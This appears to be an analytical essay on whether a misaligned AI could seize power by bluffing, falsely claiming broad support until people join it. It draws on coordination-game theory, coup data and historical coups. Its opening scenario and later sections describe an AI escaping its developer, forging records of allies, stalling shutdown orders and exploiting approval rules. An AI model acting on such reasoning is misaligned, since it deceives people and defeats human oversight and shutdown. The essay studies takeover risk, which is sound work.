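# Could a Misaligned AI Bluff Its Way to Real Power Before Being Found Out?

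## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Most writing on how such a system could take power concerns systems that are already strong, or that grow strong in secret by breaking into computers, making money or designing weapons. A weak system might instead gain power by falsely claiming to be winning. People who want to be on the winning side could then supply the money, offices and labour that make the claim true. A self-fulfilling bluff is a false claim of strength that becomes true because people act on it.

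In a small version of this scenario, an AI agent might escape its developer's control and run on a few rented servers, with several thousand dollars and no weapons. It writes to forty people, including a deputy minister, a fund manager, a colonel and the head of operations at a data-centre company. All forty are fence-sitters, people with something to contribute who wait to see which side will win. Each receives forged letters and bank records suggesting that most of the other thirty-nine joined the AI last month. These allies are phantom support, meaning that they seem to exist but do not. The fund manager dislikes the arrangement but sends money, because people who back a winner early usually do better than those who back it late. The deputy minister finds reasons to delay a shutdown order. The operations chief hears about the delay and offers the AI some machines. By the time an auditor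 proves that the AI invented its list of allies, most of the people on it have become real allies.

The argument that this could happen has five premises:

1. Expectations about who will win decide some struggles.
2. An AI can cheaply make the people who matter believe that it is winning.
3. Those people join it rather than resist it, and they bring real resources.
4. Enough of them join before exposure, the moment when the people who matter learn that the claim was false and know that the others have learned it too.
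5. They stay after exposure.

If all five hold, an AI that began with almost nothing ends up with power that no longer depends on the false claim.

Whether expectations ever decide a struggle is a question about human politics that we can answer from history, without studying AI. The other premises are more open to doubt. Someone who believes that an AI is winning may fight harder against it or call the police, so belief (premise 2) does not bring recruits (premise 3) by itself. The window, the time between the first false claim and its exposure, may be too short for anyone to commit much. And people who joined only because they expected the AI to win have an obvious reason to leave when they learn that it made up its strength, unless real support has by then passed the tipping point above which it keeps growing without phantom support.

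The argument needs all five premises to hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 33 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, it would have about a 3 per cent chance. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the figures only illustrate how they combine. Repeated attempts by many AI systems would raise the chance that one of them works, though people would also learn to check from every failed attempt.

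### Misaligned AI, and four ideas about crowds

A misaligned AI need not hate anyone or be conscious. A system whose only aim after training is to raise a company's sales might resist being shut down simply because it could not raise sales afterwards. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) uses a slightly stricter definition, under which the system acts autonomously towards a goal contrary to that of its developers or users. The paper concerns AI used inside the company that develops it. According to the paper, such a system would probably want to escape the restrictions on its actions, for instance by copying its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server, and it could seek help by influencing employees' decisions.

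In a coordination game, each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Suppose one of many officials is deciding whether to join the AI, with made-up payoffs. If most of the others stay out, staying out is worth 3 and joining is worth 0, because the government punishes the few who joined. If most of the others join, joining is worth 2 and staying out is worth 1, because the AI's side now hands out the jobs. If the official thinks the chance that most others will join is p, joining is worth 2p on average and staying out is worth 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p. Joining is the better choice once p is above three quarters.

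In this example, an AI that can raise the officials' estimate from 60 to 80 per cent gets all of them to join it, even though it has become no stronger. Yet every official would have preferred that they all stay out, which was worth 3 to each of them instead of 2. So people can join an AI that none of them wants in charge. Formal models of regime change, in which a government falls if enough people attack it, build on the same structure.

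A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose ten generals separately discover that the AI forged its list of allies. If each thinks the other nine still believe the list, each still expects them to join, so each general's best choice is unchanged. A public announcement would tell the generals nothing new about the list, but it would change what each expects the others to do. Exposure, in the sense used in premise 4, therefore requires more than a few people finding out.

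Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for professing a preference in public, under social pressure, that differs from the one held in private. Kuran used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including the people who took part. It could both help and hinder a bluffing AI. If the AI claims that many silent people already favour it, the claim is hard to refute because no one can tell from their silence what they prefer. But some of the AI's own recruits will be pretending to support it, and it cannot easily tell which.

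The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades in 1992. A cascade begins when people who choose one after another stop using their own information because earlier choices seem to outweigh it. In the simplest case, each person has a private hint about the right choice and can see earlier people's choices but not their hints. If each hint is right two times in three, the first two people will both draw wrong hints, and so choose wrongly, one time in nine. The third person may hold a correct hint, but one hint does not outweigh two visible choices, so the third person reasonably copies them, as does everyone after that. A forger who can fake the first two choices can start a cascade deliberately, and phantom support is one way to fake them. But cascades are fragile because they rest on so little information, and one credible public report can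 reverse them.

A cascade and a coordination game give an undecided person different reasons to follow a crowd. In a cascade, the crowd's behaviour is evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on the crowd, whereas in a coordination game the fact that matters is whether others join. Only a coordination game can make a false claim of strength true, although a cascade can help gather the crowd.

### What sets the bluff apart

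A lie about how much support someone has can become true if enough people believe it. If an AI agent falsely tells forty officials that thirty of them support it, thirty may come to support it because they believe the claim. An ordinary lie stays false however many people believe it. If the agent reports that it has backed up a company's files when it has not, the files are still not backed up, even if the manager believes the report.

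A bluffer can make claims about the present or forecasts about the future. "Half the ministry is with me" is a claim about the present, which someone could disprove with a few telephone calls. "I am going to win" is a forecast, which nobody can refute until the struggle is over, and an AI that expects its bluff to work may have decent grounds for making it. A clever bluffer would therefore rely on forecasts as much as possible, although a forecast without visible support may not persuade anyone.

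The claim can be dishonest even if it later comes true. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, counts a signal as deceptive if it meets three conditions: the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. This definition does not require deciding whether an AI has intentions. Nor does the receiver's belief have to be false. An AI that thinks it will probably lose but persuades people that it will probably win has deceived them, even if their response then makes it win.

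*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models for manipulation over several turns of conversation, has a category for bluffing. A model bluffs when its private reasoning records that it lacks authority, leverage or certainty, but its message to the user exaggerates its control or outside threats. This definition captures the false claim well. Whether the claim becomes self-fulfilling depends on who believes it and what they control, and a conversation with a single user can show little about that.

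A real show of strength, unlike a bluff, would survive inspection. If an AI announces that it will black out a city in an hour, and then does, it has shown that it can. Such an act is a costly signal, meaning that a weak claimant either cannot perform it or would have to give up too much for faking it to be worthwhile. A forged letter is not a costly signal, because a weak claimant can produce one as easily as a strong one can.

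An AI might also persuade people about its aims, winning followers by convincing them that it is wise, kind or deserving of freedom. These followers join because they want it to win, and they may stay when it is losing. People recruited by a bluff about its strength may loathe it. News that the AI is weak gives them a reason to leave, but it may give believers a reason to work harder. A real movement would probably contain both sorts of people, and some who could not say which they were.

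The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment that many governments support, separates passive from active loss of control, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains the difference. In the passive kind, people delegate important decisions to AI systems, out of competitive pressure or trust, until oversight becomes impractical. In the active kind, an AI behaves in ways that circumvent or oppose oversight. The bluff is active, but it resembles the passive kind in that people hand over the power themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions several motives for doing so, including malice, a belief that less human control would be good, and emotional attachment to AI systems, but stresses how uncertain it is that such motives are common. The bluff relies instead on people's fear of ending up on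 the losing side.

### Where the idea appears in writing on AI

Little work studies the self-fulfilling AI bluff directly, though parts of it appear in work on other questions. In Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, AIs recruit human allies in several ways, including by promising that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better. But Karnofsky calls this promise genuine. The AIs in the essay may number hundreds of millions of copies and have a good chance of winning. They do use fakery to hide from a company what they are doing on its servers, but this conceals their strength rather than exaggerating it.

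The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, suggested replacing the picture of humans against robots with one of humans against other humans whose AI advisers end up as the real rulers. In a talk some months later, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process. The conqueror offers people a better Schelling point (an outcome they settle on because each expects the others to) than rival claimants do, beats the rivals one at a time, and gains allies with each victory. This account is close to premises 1 and 3, although the conqueror's victories are real.

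*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a late 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, comes closest to a full treatment of the claim. "Memetic" refers to ideas that spread from person to person, and the cocoon is a protective layer of human supporters. The post assumes an AI of middling capability. The AI understands history, power structures and human psychology in detail, perhaps better than any person does, and can shape beliefs on a large scale. Because it either can't seize physical infrastructure or would run too high a risk of being detected and shut down if it tried, it first makes itself hard to switch off.

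The scenario begins with the 25 to 30 per cent of the public who, the author estimates, readily take up fanatical beliefs. Institutions then find it profitable or prudent to serve this base, and the upper classes follow out of persuasion or self-interest. The AI gives each audience a different message. Devoted followers get something like a religion. More detached followers can treat that religion as a metaphor for a successful partnership with the AI. The most sophisticated are told, "You can't win—so help us and join the ride." The post comes very close to the idea of a bluff here, because it adds that a clear-headed person who accepts this last message has a reason to help keep everyone else deceived.

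Unlike a bluffer, the AI in the post already has millions of real followers by the time sophisticated people hear that resistance is futile, so what they hear is at worst an exaggeration. Its plan doesn't depend on gaining power before it is exposed. The post also gives a reason to doubt that a bluff aimed at a small group would work. Winning over a few company insiders might split the company, and alarmed legislators, citizens or foreign states could still have the AI shut down. A bluffer could claim that those outsiders have joined too, but then many more people could check the claim.

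*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes its argument as very uncertain. The argument depends on AI making no sudden leap in capability through self-improvement and staying at the middling level for an extended period. The most important objection, for the bluff as well, is that an AI with a quicker route to power would not need this one. The paper concedes that its argument depends on these conditions, but answers that the gap in abilities is real, since the cleverest humans have swayed whole nations and still could not hack all the world's infrastructure. That seems right, but it gives little indication of how long AI systems would remain in the gap. Vladimir Nesov told the author that if quicker routes exist, and many groups can build AIs able to use them, at least one of those AIs will probably try a quicker route first.

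A bluff needs less time than a mass movement, so a short gap hurts it less. But a claim to be winning draws attention at once, whereas a mass movement can pass for a fashion or a business for years. An AI that expects to be much stronger next year therefore does better to keep quiet until then. Bluffing suits a system that is weak now and won't get the chance to grow stronger, perhaps because its developer is about to retrain or replace it.

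*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a theoretical paper on bargains between humans and AIs, considers arrangements that humans make while they still have leverage, with timing that depends on evaluations of the AI. A capable AI then has the opposite incentive, to appear less capable than it is. If strong systems tend to hide their strength, a claim of strength is some evidence of weakness, and fence-sitters who realize this should discount the claim. They could not dismiss it entirely, because a system that had already put itself beyond the reach of shutdown would have less reason to hide.

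## When expecting a winner helps to make one

Economists usually study premise 1, that expectations about who will win decide some struggles, with a game of regime change. They have applied it to currency crises, bank runs and revolutions. In the game, many people choose at the same time whether to join an attack on an existing order, such as a government. The order falls if the share who join, A, is at least as large as the order's strength, θ (theta), so an order with a strength of 0.6 falls when at least 60 per cent join. Each joiner gains b if the order falls and loses k if it survives, while people who stay out get nothing either way.

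Expectations can decide the outcome only when θ is above 0 and at most 1. If θ is 0 or below, the order falls even when nobody joins, so a bluffer only has to wait. If θ is above 1, the order survives even when everybody joins, so no bluff about support can succeed.

Suppose θ is 0.6 and this is common knowledge. If each person expects everyone else to join, joining brings b, so they all join and the order falls. If each expects nobody else to join, a lone joiner would lose k, so they all stay out and the order survives. Both outcomes are equilibria, because nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. θ, b and k are the same in both, and only people's expectations differ. In this version of the game, a bluffer who could switch everyone's expectations could bring down any order with a strength of up to 1.

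The letter b stands for how much better joining is than staying out if most others join, and k for how much worse it is if most others stay out. For the officials in the earlier example, b is 1 and k is 3. Threats can raise b, and so can promises. If the AI convinced the officials that staying out would be worth −2 after its victory, instead of 1, b would rise from 1 to 4 with no extra reward for joining. But b is small if everyone will enjoy the new order whether or not they helped bring it about.

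### Small doubts about strength

In practice nobody knows θ exactly, and this changes the result a good deal. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied global games, in which chance sets the payoffs and each player sees them with a small private error. In one two-person example, investing earns v if both players invest and v − 1 if only one does, and not investing earns nothing. If both players know that v is 0.3, they may both invest or both hold back. If each has only a private hint about v, however accurate, the only rule left is to invest when the hint is above one half. A player whose hint is exactly one half thinks the other player's hint is equally likely to be higher or lower, so investing is worth nothing on average. When v is 0.3, neither player invests, even though both would gain by investing together.

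In the regime-change game, the same reasoning works inwards from both ends of the scale. Someone whose hint puts θ well above 1 stays out whatever the others do. Someone with a slightly lower hint knows that many others have probably seen hints above 1, so they stay out too, and so on down the scale. At the other end, people whose hints put θ below 0 join whatever the others do, which encourages people with slightly higher hints to join too. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, θ*, and the order survives only if its strength is above it.

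Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, a survey of the theory, give a short cut for finding the cutoff when hints are very precise. Take a person whose hint falls exactly on it. People with lower hints join and people with higher hints stay out, but this person has no idea how their own hint ranks among the others. Every share of joiners from 0 to 1 therefore seems equally likely to them, and the chance that the share is at least θ is 1 − θ. At the cutoff, joining and staying out must be equally good:

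(1 − θ)b = θk, so θ* = b/(b + k).

With b at 1 and k at 3, the cutoff is 0.25. The officials would therefore bring down an order with a strength of 0.2 but not one with a strength of 0.3, even though 30 per cent of them would be enough to bring down the stronger order. Raising b to 3 moves the cutoff to 0.5.

So expectations are limited by what people can gain or lose and by how strong the order seems. An AI that wanted to win honestly would have to raise the gain (b), lower the loss (k) or weaken the order. But *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) shows that as people's private hints about the order's strength become very precise, nearly everyone attacks an order just below the cutoff and almost nobody attacks one just above it. A small lie might therefore bring down one government but not another that looks the same from outside.

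### How large the lie would have to be

The errors in a global game are random, but a bluffer introduces errors that all go in the same direction. Suppose the AI falsely claims that a share f of the people has already joined. Everyone believes the claim and expects the others to believe it, and the AI doesn't otherwise distort their hints about θ. The person at the cutoff now thinks the remaining people need to supply only part of the required support, and so estimates the chance of success as (1 − θ)/(1 − f) instead of 1 − θ. The cutoff rises to 1 − (1 − f)k/(b + k). The table shows how much support the AI would have to falsely claim against orders of different strengths.

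| Strength of the order (θ) | Phantom support needed if b = 1 and k = 3 | Phantom support needed if b = 3 and k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | none |
| 0.40 | 20% | none |
| 0.55 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.85 | 80% | 70% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

Once the AI claims that enough people have joined, everyone joins and the claim comes true. Such a bluff can work against any order in the middle range, but the stronger the order, the larger the lie has to be. Against an order with a strength of 0.85, the AI would have to tell the officials that four fifths of them had already joined, and they are best placed to know that this is false. Better rewards make the necessary lie much smaller against weak orders but hardly change it against strong ones. The calculation assumes that people believe the claim completely, which favors the AI, since people often know when they are reading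 propaganda.

Public information can restore some of the independent effect of expectations. Angeletos and colleagues show that the game has a single outcome exactly when the typical error in private hints is no more than about 2.5 times the square of the typical error in public information. If the public error is 0.2, the private error can be up to about 0.1. If the public error is 0.1, the private error can be only up to about 0.025. When private hints are less precise than that, the game can again have several outcomes, and neither the payoffs nor the order's strength determines which one occurs.

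Public news has this effect because it creates common knowledge. Morris and Shin use this to explain why markets can react strongly to a central banker who only repeats what traders already knew. An AI that broadcast its claim to all forty people at once would therefore gain more than one that sent each person the same claim privately. Broadcasting the claim would also let all forty compare what they know.

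Defenders can use expectations too. In Morris and Shin's model of a currency attack, a central bank that holds larger reserves, or arranges a line of credit with foreign banks, raises the share of speculators needed to break the currency. When speculators have very precise information about the economy, the whole benefit comes from deterring attacks rather than withstanding them. A well-known and recently tested way of shutting down an AI might likewise deter people from helping the AI, even if nobody ever used it outside tests.

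A failed attack also strengthens the order's position, because its survival shows everyone that it was strong enough to withstand the attempt. In the repeated game that Angeletos and colleagues analyse, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks again after the first failure. Further attacks become possible only if people receive enough new information about θ, and the game can then alternate between quiet periods and periods in which a large attack could happen. If one AI's bluff failed, the next AI to try one against the same government would probably find it harder to recruit people. A much more capable AI might not, since people would have reason to think that the balance of strength had changed.

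### Coups and laboratory tests

In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) fitted the game to real attempts to overthrow governments. Their data come from the Cline Center's Coup d'État Project and cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Of 10,764 country-years (one country in one year), 839 had at least one coup attempt, and 376 of those (about 45 per cent) had a successful one.

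The paper separates how desirable a coup is, meaning the benefit b to participants, from how feasible it is, which depends on the government's strength θ. In the model, an attempt occurs whenever b is positive, and θ then helps determine whether it succeeds. Baker and colleagues found that higher incomes, faster growth, longer-lasting institutions and more democracy were all associated with a lower b. Their estimates of what makes a government strong are less precise, because only the years with attempts provide information about it. Coup-proofing, the arrangements leaders adopt to make coups harder, was even associated with weaker governments, perhaps because leaders who feel threatened adopt more of it.

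The simplest version of the model, which leaves out all differences between countries, gives a rough estimate of how many of these struggles expectations could have decided. It puts the average strength of a government at 0.4, with a standard deviation of 1. About 34 per cent of governments would then have a strength below 0 and would fall to any attempt, about 27 per cent would be above 1 and could not fall, and the remaining 38 per cent would be in between. Since the model puts the overall success rate at about 45 per cent, roughly 10 in every 100 attempts succeeded because enough people joined, and 28 failed but would have succeeded if enough people had joined. A well-placed bluff might have changed the outcome of those 28. But the paper sets the standard deviation at 1 by convention, and a different choice would change all of these shares. The estimate therefore suggests that premise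 1 could matter for a good many coups, but gives little idea of the true number.

Baker and colleagues also used rough information about how many people took part, treating conspiratorial coups as having less than 10 per cent participation and popular ones as having more than 90 per cent. None of the 198 conspiratorial attempts succeeded, compared with 71 of the 82 popular ones. This is consistent with participation affecting success, but a success rate of exactly zero looks suspicious. Plots that the authorities discover early stay small and fail, so some coups may have been labelled conspiratorial partly because they failed.

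With this information, Baker and colleagues could estimate how well people know a government's strength. In the versions with country differences, the typical error in a private hint is about 1.75 times as large as the spread in governments' strength. This estimate suggests that potential plotters know rather little, so the cutoff b/(b + k), which assumes very precise hints, is only a rough guide to real coups. The estimate is also not very far below 2.51, the level above which the model could have several equilibria. The method requires a single equilibrium, so they assumed one, and their results cannot show whether expectations alone ever decided a coup's outcome.

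Their test of better information seems at first to count against the bluff. For the 398 coups with full data, they estimated what would have happened if information had been one standard deviation more reliable. The expected number of successes rose only from 173 to 173.4, while the number of large coups that failed fell from 3 to about 1.2. By comparison, a similar increase in democracy cut the number of attempts by about 7 per cent.

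But the information test could not have changed the number of attempts, because in the model that number depends only on b. The test also varies random error, whereas a bluff pushes everyone's beliefs in the same direction. People can have precise information about a government and still all be wrong in the same way if someone forged it. The result shows that random error rarely decides coups in this model, but it has little bearing on deliberate deception.

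Laboratory experiments are another reason to be cautious about the cutoff. Baker and colleagues report that Heinemann found in 2024 only limited support for the theory's predictions in coordination games whose players differed from one another. Helland and colleagues found in 2021 that models of limited reasoning often explained people's choices better than the theory did. In these models, some people start from a crude guess about the others, some respond to that guess, and some respond to those responses, but nobody follows the chain of reasoning to its end.

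Limited reasoning could make a bluff more effective. Suppose the officials, with b at 1 and k at 3, have accurate hints about θ and simply guess that half the others will join. They will join whenever θ seems to be below 0.5, instead of the 0.25 that full reasoning gives. If the AI could get them to start from a guess of 80 per cent, they would join whenever θ seemed to be below 0.8. A few more steps of reasoning would hardly change this when the hints are very accurate, because each step moves the cutoff only a little. Limited reasoning could also make a bluff less effective, since people who start by assuming that nobody will join an AI would stay out almost regardless of the payoffs.

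### What an AI would have to bring down

For an AI, the existing order might be the ability to shut it down, the board of the company that runs it, or a state. These differ greatly in strength. The rules about who can act alone matter as much as anyone's courage or loyalty.

Suppose ten people can each switch the AI off alone. The AI needs all ten on its side, so θ is 1. With b at 1 and k at 3, each of them would have to be more than 75 per cent sure that the other nine had all joined, so one honest conversation could end the bluff. If shutdown instead requires all ten to approve, one refusal protects the AI and θ is only 0.1. The AI then needs only one supporter and has no reason to bluff about the others. Rules that require several people's approval protect a company against a rash or malicious employee, but for an AI's shutdown they can lower θ from the top of the middle range to the bottom.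 If it takes four refusals to block a shutdown, θ is 0.4, and expectations about colleagues could matter most there.

An AI that has copied itself to many servers is harder to stop, because every copy has to be shut down and one cooperative host may be enough for it to survive. But surviving on one host gives the AI little power, and the host's electricity and network providers may still be able to cut off service.

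A company's board falls in the middle range almost by definition. If five votes out of nine decide a question, θ is about 0.56. The cutoff for very precise hints reaches that level only when b is at least 1.25 times k, so directors who fear lawsuits or prosecution would need a large reward. The game also assumes a large crowd, so it describes only roughly a board of nine people who can meet without the AI. Winning the vote might not settle much either, because shareholders, courts and governments can overrule or replace a board.

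Whether a state lies in the middle range depends on the state and on what the AI wants from it. Past coups suggest that many governments have been weak enough to fall if enough officers and officials turned against them. But people who attempt coups are often soldiers or politicians who already have some power, and they probably act when the government looks weak. An AI with no troops would need the same officers to take more personal risk for a stranger, and even if it won over one capital, it would still face foreign states. A rich, long-standing democracy with several independent security services may well be above 1 for any group an AI could plausibly reach.

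The AI could gain without overthrowing a state, though. In the opening scenario, the deputy minister only delays a shutdown order. If three officials in a chain of eight could together stall that order, the order's strength would be 0.375, even if no coup could topple the country's government. A bluffing AI would do better to start with an order like that than with the government itself.

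## Coups that were won or lost on who seemed to be winning

The best historical evidence that seeming to win can decide a struggle comes from military coups. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that officers tend to back whichever side they expect most other officers to back, even when they prefer the other. Singh interviewed coup participants for about 300 hours and compiled a dataset of 471 attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000. Singh counted an attempt as successful if it displaced the government for at least a week and a substantively different one took control (quoted in Anderson, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, 2016). *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) puts the number of successes in Singh's dataset at 238, or just over half.

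### Making a fact

One older view treats a coup as a battle and another treats it as an election. In the battle view, the side with better tactics and more force wins. Singh replies, as the historian Danny Orbach explains in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), that both sides want to rule the country rather than ruin it in a civil war, so they are reluctant to use heavy force and usually surrender or flee when events turn against them. Edward Luttwak, who wrote the handbook most associated with the battle view, *Coup d'État*, comes close to agreeing. In the revised edition, he calls guns an aid to persuasion and observes that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use them much.

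In the election view, the side that wins over more of the undecided prevails. But most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their politics had little to do with which side they took. They said they chose the likely winner to protect themselves and their soldiers. Officers who joined a junta may prefer to give that reason years later rather than admit they liked the junta. However, Singh also interviewed officers who had sided with the government, and they had less to excuse.

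Singh models the officers' choice as a battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want different outcomes but would both rather agree than split. Suppose, using made-up payoffs, that a loyal colonel gets 2 if the army unites behind the government, 1 if it unites behind the coup, and 0 if it splits and soldiers start shooting at one another. If the colonel thinks the chance that the rest of the army will back the coup is p, joining is worth p on average and resisting is worth 2(1 − p), so joining is better once p is above two thirds. For a colonel who favours the coup, the 2 and the 1 are swapped, so joining is better once p is above one third. Both colonels therefore join if they put the chance at 70 per cent, neither joins if they put it at 30 per cent, and their politics affect the choice only when p is between one third and two thirds.

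Singh calls creating that expectation "making a fact." Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, describes it as bluffing officers into believing that most of the army has already defected. Plotters typically seize the main broadcaster, silence the other stations and announce that they have won. According to Singh, they should not use the broadcast to argue that their cause is just. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh said that plotters usually claim control before they have it. Unit commanders who believe them then support them and suppress the opposition, which puts the plotters in control.

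If this account is right, plotters whose word carries weight with other officers should succeed more often than plotters who merely command fighting units. Singh sorts coups by whether they came from the top of the military (usually generals), the middle (majors to colonels, who command the fighting units) or the bottom (captains and below), and finds that success becomes more likely as rank rises. Albrecht and colleagues found a similar gap in a newer dataset of 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017. Elite officers, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of ruling juntas, succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts (about 146 of 191), while all other officers succeeded in 29 per cent (about 83 of 286).

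Sutton objects that rank may just measure hard power, since a general can give orders to more troops. The newer dataset partly answers this, because it sorts plotters by their place in the political elite instead of by rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel in both of the Egyptian coups he led, and Albrecht and colleagues class him as an outsider in 1952 but as an insider in 1954, when he sat on the junta. By another researcher's coding, 49 of the outsiders' coups included a general and 40 of the insiders' coups did not. But a defence minister has both credibility and troops, so either could explain the gap in success rates. Capozza (2026) adds in *When Coups Win* that plotters move when their prospects seem to justify the risk of hanging, so success rates partly measure how much risk they will accept.

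Singh's other statistical evidence is that coups are more likely to succeed where earlier ones did. Officers who have seen several coups succeed may well expect the next one to succeed. Yet the same pattern would appear if some governments were weak and stayed weak. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, also doubts that earlier failures would matter much if the army respects the new leader. The statistics are compatible with Singh's theory, but the individual cases are better evidence because they show what people claimed and who believed it.

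### Moscow, Berlin and Tokyo

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. By Singh's theory they should have won, since the top military officers supported them. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, opposed them but had much less force behind him. According to Orbach's summary of Singh's account, Yeltsin's side ran an extensive misinformation campaign that portrayed the plotters as decrepit old men without support, whose officers and soldiers were leaving them in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and at the last moment they called off an attack on the parliament. The coup collapsed on its third day.

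The plotters were best placed to check Yeltsin's claim, since they could have questioned their commanders or given the order and seen what happened. But a commander may not know whether soldiers will fire on a crowd until the moment comes, and a public refusal would have ended the coup at once. As a result, nobody learned how many would have obeyed. Some of the defections were real, so Yeltsin's claim was probably partly bluff and partly true. It is still the best of these cases for premise 1, because the side with less force won without a battle, and Yeltsin could do this by making the plotters doubt their troops, even if those troops never joined him.

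In Berlin on 20 July 1944, officers who had tried to kill Hitler with a bomb made a bolder claim, which failed. They told their colleagues that the entire army had joined them, and this influenced many officers in the early afternoon, while nobody could be sure whether Hitler was alive. Most of the army opposed the coup, but with units spread across Europe, an officer in Berlin would have struggled to find that out in an afternoon.

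Hitler's survival was much easier to establish. The conspirators had failed to take the radio stations, and in the late afternoon the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, broadcast the news that Hitler was alive. The broadcast made his survival common knowledge among the officers, and even people who had supported the conspiracy began to desert it. The conspirators kept insisting that the whole army was with them, but both sides had assumed from the start that soldiers would not follow the generals against a living Hitler. The claim about the army lasted only a few hours because it depended on the claim that Hitler was dead, which one broadcast could refute.

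The outcome of the February 1936 coup attempt in Tokyo depended on what the emperor wanted. Junior officers leading more than a thousand soldiers assassinated political and military leaders and occupied large parts of the city centre. They accepted the emperor's authority as divine, and in effect claimed to be rescuing him from treacherous advisers. On the first day the army's leaders seemed divided, the rebels' sympathisers held the better positions, and some undecided officers considered joining. But the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt, and told his generals that he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if they failed to act.

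Few people could ask the emperor what he wanted, so the rebels' claim was hard to check until he made his wishes clear. After that, Orbach writes, nobody who mattered could support them. The revolt lasted into a fourth day only because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in central Tokyo. Spain's 1981 coup attempt was similar. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose it, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it. A bluffer who claims a powerful person's support needs that person to stay silent or out of reach.

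### Turkey and the president's phone call

By the time of the Turkish coup of 2016, plotters could no longer silence everyone by seizing one station. *Turkey* (Esen and Gumuscu, 2017) gives the coup's timing almost hour by hour. At about 10 p.m. on 15 July, fighter jets flew over Ankara and tanks blocked the bridges in Istanbul. The plotters seized the public broadcaster and released a statement from a "Peace at Home Council" that named no leader. They were in fact mostly brigadier generals and colonels. The top commanders had refused to join, and the plotters were holding the chief of the general staff captive.

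The prime minister called the operation an insurrection on live television at about 11 p.m. Just after midnight, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk, a private channel, by video call on a phone. He said that only a minority of the armed forces was involved and asked people to go out into the squares. About two hours after the coup began, viewers could see that he was alive and free. The plotters raided the channel's studios afterwards, too late to stop people from seeing him. By early morning it was clear that most of the armed forces did not support them.

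Orbach treats this as evidence against Singh, because the plotters occupied a major station, tried to present the coup as finished and still lost. Singh replies that they did it badly. They left CNN Türk on the air and had a newsreader read out an anonymous statement, which was less credible than a general showing his face and announcing that he is taking charge. A general probably wouldn't take that risk unless he expected to succeed. RUSI's *A Coup to End Coups in Turkey?* also blames the failure on the lack of a communications strategy, although it warns that reliable details about the plot were scarce.

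Singh has a fair point, since *Seizing Power* stressed the content of the broadcast two years before the Turkish coup. But if critics judge a message only after they know the result, they can explain any failure by calling the message poor. Singh's theory would be easier to test if someone rated the broadcasts without knowing which coups had succeeded.

The crowds are a second difficulty for Singh, who holds that street demonstrations are unlikely to stop a successful coup. In Ankara's Mamak district, ruling party officials met within fifteen minutes of the first news and had contacted 105,000 party members within half an hour. Thousands of people then kept the tanks at the local army base from leaving. Across the country, officials told imams in more than 86,000 mosques to recite a prayer in defiance of the coup. In Istanbul, local authorities parked some 6,000 trucks and earthmovers across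 roads and other access points.

Esen and Gumuscu think this resistance undermined the plotters' morale and may have kept cautious officers from joining them. That fits Singh's theory quite well, except for its claim about demonstrations. But a truck parked across the gate of a base stops a tank whatever the crew believes about who is winning, so the battle view also explains part of the night.

### How far the evidence reaches

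Orbach first objects to Singh's choice of cases. Singh's dataset starts in 1950, so it leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan, and it overrepresents Africa and Latin America. Of the eight cases Singh studied closely, seven are from Ghana, and Good Authority dates them all between 1967 and 1981. Ghanaian officers in those years had seen coups before and knew roughly how their colleagues would behave. Anderson similarly argues that countries where bloodless coups are routine need a different analysis from a country like Chile, where the 1973 coup broke with a long democratic tradition.

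Ghana's 1967 coup attempt also shows how a bluff can end. According to Singh, it nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled the messaging and left senior officers too confused to resist. Rabinowitz points out that it collapsed when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz takes this to mean that loyalty mattered more than messaging, but it can also mean that confusion protected the plotters only until someone went to see what was happening.

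Orbach's larger complaint is about ideology. Singh holds that officers' beliefs hardly matter, but Orbach argues that devotion to Hitler and to the emperor decided the outcomes in Berlin and Tokyo. These views are partly compatible. An officer in Berlin who privately despised Hitler still had reason to stay out of the coup if he expected his soldiers to remain loyal. In that case ideology affects the outcome by shaping what officers expect others to do, as Singh's theory allows, although it also limits which claims anyone will believe.

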